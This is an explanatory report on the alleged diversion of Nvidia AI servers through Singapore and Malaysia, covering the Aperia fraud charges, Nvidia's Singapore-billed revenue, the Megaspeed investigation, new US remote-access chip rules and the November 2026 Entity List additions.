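The alleged resales could be important to the case against Aperia. If the company told Dell that it would be the end user and then sold the servers to Superphi, the statement was untrue whatever Superphi did with them. Prosecutors could show this with invoices and bank records from Singapore, without tracing a server through Malaysia. They would still have to prove dishonesty, for example by showing that Aperia intended to resell the servers when it placed the order.

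### The defence and the state of the cases

Wei and the three Aperia companies are contesting every charge. In a statement on 6 July 2026, their lawyers at WongPartnership said the charges concerned commercial transactions with suppliers and customers in the United States and elsewhere, which had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions. They asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026). BIS did rewrite its chip limits in October 2023, weeks before the first alleged false statement. That might help explain confusion over which servers needed a licence, but it less obviously answers a charge of misstating who would use them.

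The latest hearings with published dates were pre-trial conferences for Wei and the Aperia companies on 14 August 2026. No trial of any defendant had been reported by early December 2026, and no court had ruled on whether the allegations are true.

### Where these sales would appear in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia sold these chips to the server makers, so Aperia's presence in Singapore did not affect Nvidia's Singapore-billed revenue. That revenue may never have included sales of these chips.

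The chips could instead have entered Nvidia's Singapore-billed revenue through the server makers. Police said the Dell company that Aperia allegedly deceived was the Singapore branch of Dell Global B.V. If Nvidia invoiced that branch, or another Dell office in Singapore, for the chips, it would have counted them as Singapore-billed revenue from a US-based customer. This is an inference, because the branch sold servers but no public document shows that it bought chips from Nvidia.

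On that assumption, similar sales in 2025 could be part of the 99% of controlled chips billed to Singapore that Nvidia attributed to US-based customers. The sales in the Singapore case mostly came too early to be included, because Nvidia's statement covers orders from 27 January 2025 onwards and the alleged deception ended the following month. If Asus, a Taiwanese company, ordered the chips in any Asus servers, those chips would not be part of the 99%.

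The amounts are also small compared with Nvidia's Singapore-billed revenue. Nvidia billed about $26 billion to Singapore between November 2023 and January 2025, and the estimated $390 million is 1.5% of that. Nvidia would have received less than $390 million, assuming that prosecutors were adding up the prices of complete servers. Even if every chip in the case had been billed to Singapore, the sales would account for less than 7% of the $6 billion by which Singapore billings outgrew Nvidia's data-centre business. However, the estimate dates from the first weeks of the investigation and covers only three defendants, so total diversion through Singapore could be higher.

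The servers did physically enter Singapore, but as sales by server makers they fall outside the figure Tan gave parliament for Nvidia's deliveries there.

### The chips and the Malaysian leg

Singapore's authorities have not publicly identified the chips. In March 2025 Shanmugam said only that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips", though some newspapers used "likely" when reporting his similar remark about export-controlled items. The published charges do not name a model.

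The price is some indirect evidence that the machines were advanced AI servers. If the 917 servers were roughly the same ones that prosecutors valued at $250 million, which nobody has confirmed, they cost about $273,000 each. That is about right for a server with eight H100s, since the GPUs alone would cost $240,000 at an assumed $30,000 apiece. At eight GPUs per server, the 917 servers would have held some 7,300 GPUs.

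The alleged deception is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Until April 2025, buyers could send H20s to China without a US licence, so they had little reason to hide the end user of a server containing them. A reseller might still lie for commercial reasons, such as to get a price or an allocation that the manufacturer reserved for end users.

The final destination is also unknown. The Ministry of Home Affairs' statement of 12 November, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), describes servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. Police were investigating whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. The statement covers the wider investigation, including Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that police began examining in the same month as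 Aperia. Singapore had asked other governments for records. Super Micro had provided only limited cooperation.

On 6 March 2025, three days after Shanmugam's briefing, Malaysia's trade minister said there were no findings that servers with Nvidia chips had moved from Singapore to Malaysia, according to Bernama's *No Finding, Report On Malaysia's Link In Nvidia Chip Fraud Case*. He added that an investigation had begun. Later that month, his ministry said the shipments had not violated the Strategic Trade Act, Malaysia's main export-control law, because AI chips were not on its list of controlled items. The ministry was still checking for breaches of other laws. It also said that Malaysia, like Singapore, did not recognise unilateral export restrictions, according to The Star's *No violation of STA 2010 in recent Nvidia case* (2025).

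Malaysian police nevertheless opened an investigation under the same act in April 2025 into whether the country was a transit hub and whether local companies had acted as proxies. In November 2026 the home minister called the inquiry "very complex" and announced no findings, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). If the trade ministry read the act correctly in 2025, the act offers little basis for charges over the chips themselves. Malaysia has required permits to export American AI chips since July 2025, but the requirement came too late to cover any servers that had already left.

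Singapore and Malaysia also give different impressions of their cooperation. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysia for information. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in November 2026 that his government had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Anwar was speaking about Megaspeed, and he may not have counted inquiries between police forces as formal requests.

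On 19 November, Malaysian deputy trade minister Sim Tze Tzin told parliament that Malaysia would conduct its own review of whether chips brought into or through the country had been re-exported, and whether the shipments had been legal (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Twenty months earlier, Shanmugam had raised the same question about the Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life servers.

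## The Megaspeed investigation and the US trade blacklisting, 2024–2026

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that rents out computing power from servers in data centres. US officials began investigating in 2024 whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China. Singapore's police and customs began investigating it in February 2025, in the same inquiry that led to the Aperia charges. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and neither country had reportedly charged it by early December 2026. Its reported purchases are about six times the $390 million that Singapore prosecutors estimated in the fraud cases, which is significant even compared with Nvidia's Singapore-billed revenue.

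### The company and its purchases

Megaspeed, formerly 7Road International, grew out of a Chinese gaming business with ties to the state, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The company quickly became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia.

Senator Tom Cotton (2025), relaying a New York Times report, wrote in an October letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Megaspeed's purchases came to nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in the previous year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $115.2 billion in fiscal 2025, so 2% would be about $2.3 billion. That is almost 10% of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore in the same year, and more than a third of the $6 billion by which Singapore billings outgrew Nvidia's data-centre business.

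Nvidia probably didn't bill all of this to Singapore, though. Cotton wrote that the chips took a complicated route through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions. If Nvidia sold the chips to that subsidiary, it would have recorded the revenue wherever the subsidiary received its invoices. Nvidia's restated accounts also suggest that Megaspeed didn't buy everything directly. Customers headquartered outside the United States, China and Taiwan accounted for only $4.4 billion of revenue in fiscal 2025, and Megaspeed would have made up more than half of that if it had.

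The limit is tighter for February to July 2025. According to Nvidia's 99% statement, Megaspeed and all other non-American buyers together accounted for less than $192 million of the controlled chips billed to Singapore. If Megaspeed bought more controlled chips than that in those months, the rest must have been bought through an American company or billed outside Singapore.

### Imports, offices and boxed chips

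US officials became suspicious partly because Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware. AI servers use so much electricity that a data centre's power capacity limits how many it can run. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $2.3 billion would buy about 77,000 H100s, which at 1.3 kilowatts each would draw 100 megawatts before cooling. If a company with that many chips had disclosed only 50 megawatts of data-centre capacity, about half of the chips would have to be somewhere else.

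The missing chips are not necessarily in China. Cloud companies often order chips months before a building is ready, because supply is short, and they may lease undisclosed space. They may also resell hardware to buyers who are allowed to have it. The gap is still a good reason to inspect the machines.

Cotton added that Megaspeed had near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, where the few employees rarely saw its executives, most of whom were based in China. He also wrote that US officials had found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Those chips had not gone to China and may have been waiting for installation, but nobody was using them for the declared purpose, and boxed chips are much easier to ship onward than working servers.

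### Diversion, ownership and renting

A Chinese company can use an Nvidia chip without the chip entering China. It can rent a server in Malaysia, send its data over the internet and download the trained model. Until November 2026 this was generally lawful, provided the cloud company did not know of a military or weapons-related use. Sending the same server to Shanghai without a licence would have breached US export controls.

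If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, the October 2023 rules required a licence to deliver the chips to Malaysia, even if every chip remained there. Megaspeed's incorporation in Singapore does not rule this out. Cotton asked the Commerce Department to look into the company's "suspicious ownership", but neither government has published a conclusion.

From 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts deliveries of advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent significant amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered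 in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements.

| Transaction in controlled chips | Before 19 November 2026 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment to China | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Delivery to a data centre in Malaysia whose operator has a Chinese parent | Licence needed from October 2023 | Licence needed |
| Delivery to a data centre in Malaysia whose operator has a Singapore parent and rents to Chinese clients | Generally no licence needed | Licence needed |

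Megaspeed stopped buying from Nvidia well before this change, so the older rules apply to its purchases. Evidence that Chinese clients used its servers would not by itself show a breach. Investigators would need to show that chips were sent to China, that Megaspeed was Chinese-owned, or that someone broke a more specific rule.

### Two investigations of one company

The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department gave the US account of the case in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month, BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singapore officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department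 then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The departments gave no reason for Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia had previously said that it had found no evidence of diversion, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated this about AI chips in general in May 2025, the month of the records request. The decision does not contradict those statements, since a supplier may drop a customer because investigators are asking about it, without having found any missing chips. Cotton gave a different account, writing that Megaspeed had stopped ordering after Malaysia and Singapore began cracking down on smuggling that summer.

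Singapore separately began investigating possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. The Ministry of Home Affairs said on 12 November 2026 that Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed and Alice Huang on 24 June 2025, the day of the BIS inspection. By then Commerce had been investigating for at least six months. The American statement four days later did not dispute the ministry's account or mention any earlier contact with Singapore.

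The American departments called the inspection an "enforcement action", while the ministry called it a voluntary post-shipment verification, in which inspectors visit the declared recipient to check whether the goods are there and being used as stated. BIS has no police powers in Singapore, so "voluntary" is probably the more accurate description of the inspection's legal basis. Neither government said in its November statement how many chips the inspectors expected to find or how many they found.

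Singapore police interviewed Alice Huang on the same day and impounded her passport because she was a Hong Kong resident and did not live in Singapore. In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, they concluded that there was insufficient evidence of an offence by her connected with the possible false declarations, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. For this they gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. She got her passport back on 26 February, eight months after police took it, and left that day.

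The finding applied to her, not the company. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. Prosecutors brought new charges in the server fraud case on 13 November 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged* (2026), but Megaspeed was again not among the defendants.

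The Business Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says it began in 2024* (2026) reported that some US authorities suspected Alice Huang of ties to Chinese espionage. Beijing denies this, and Singapore says it did not investigate her for it. The article also reported that Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia on 12 November and that the company reinstated him on 23 November.

### Super Micro and the dispute over cooperation

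Singapore's complaint about the United States concerns Super Micro, one of the alleged victims in the fraud cases. Police needed records from abroad because they could not tell from declarations made in Singapore what suppliers had sold or where the servers had ended up. The Ministry of Home Affairs said that Super Micro had provided only limited cooperation. Police and prosecutors asked US authorities for help with this on 7 July 2025, two weeks after the inspection of Megaspeed. Since September 2025 police have repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI, but have received little help. The ministry did not say whether Super Micro had sold servers to Megaspeed or was relevant only to other companies in the inquiry.

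US agencies have not publicly answered the complaint in any detail. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, reported that the State Department had nothing to add and the FBI did not respond. The Justice Department pointed to its March 2026 announcement of the arrest of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and two others. The three allegedly routed about $2.5 billion of servers with H200 and B200 chips to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. The department has not charged Super Micro itself.

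The arrests show that American investigators were investigating people at Super Micro, but do not explain why Singapore's requests went largely unanswered. Prosecutors may have held back evidence while they prepared a case, as they often do, but the department has not said so.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, was milder than the ministry when a reporter asked on 24 November whether the United States had helped enough. He said that Singapore had asked for information and "not all of it was forthcoming", according to *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong Pei Ting, 2026). The two governments were still trying to identify the end users of Megaspeed's chips and verify its documents, and were discussing a way for the United States to do its own enforcement. The prime minister said that Singapore did not want companies to use it as a "conduit"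 around American controls.

The sharpest public criticism in Washington was of the Commerce Department and Nvidia, not Singapore. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Commerce had not yet blacklisted Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that he also asked whether Nvidia had known its client and made a robust effort to avoid selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies". Nvidia said it had recently formed a committee to oversee export compliance. Democratic lawmakers opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced Commerce's investigation.

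The joint statement of 16 November contained no criticism of Singapore's handling of the case. But in its new chip rule, filed the same day, BIS said Singapore and the four other countries presented "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS also threatened import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls for countries that tolerate evasion. The rule's licence requirement is close to what the leaders of the House China committee had proposed for Singapore in January 2025. It also covers Malaysia, so a Singapore buyer can no longer avoid it by taking delivery across the border.

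The exemption for American companies depends on who finally receives or uses the chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A Texas server maker that orders chips for resale to a Malaysian company would count as a US-based customer in Nvidia's 99% figure, but the Malaysian buyer would not qualify for the exemption.

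### The Entity List

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users or uses, or would do so in future, as quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The government does not need to prove a crime to list a company, and BIS did not state in the rule that Megaspeed had diverted any chips.

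A committee drawn from several departments made the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), a blog post that quotes the rule. The seven companies now need a licence for every item covered by US export regulations, not just AI chips, and officials will review applications with a presumption of denial.

Besides Megaspeed International, the list names Megaspeed (Thailand), PT Megaspeed International, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions. A Commerce official told Reuters that all six had some link to Megaspeed. Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* identifies Apex as a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted chips subject to US restrictions and that it would use all legal means to protect its rights. BIS did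 not name Apex's parent in the rule or explain what Apex was supposed to have done.

The listing came 17 months after the inspection, and Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, demanded an explanation for the delay. Diplomacy may be one reason. Commerce had added no companies to the list since October 2025, and Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration was holding back more than 100 proposed additions, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Officials may also have wanted to protect the criminal investigation, but neither department gave that as a reason.

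Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, so the listing probably affects other suppliers more. It also prompted Malaysia's trade ministry to say that data-centre operators would be advised not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). If operators follow this advice, Megaspeed could lose the use of chips already running in Malaysia, whether or not it obtained them lawfully.

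Megaspeed says that it conducts lawful business, complies with US export controls and cooperated with US inspections. It also says that Alice Huang left the company in August 2025. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported on 12 November that the company had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and check its compliance. To answer the suspicion, the lawyers would need to do more than count the chips. They would need to match the serial numbers of those they found against everything Megaspeed had bought, and account for any that were missing.
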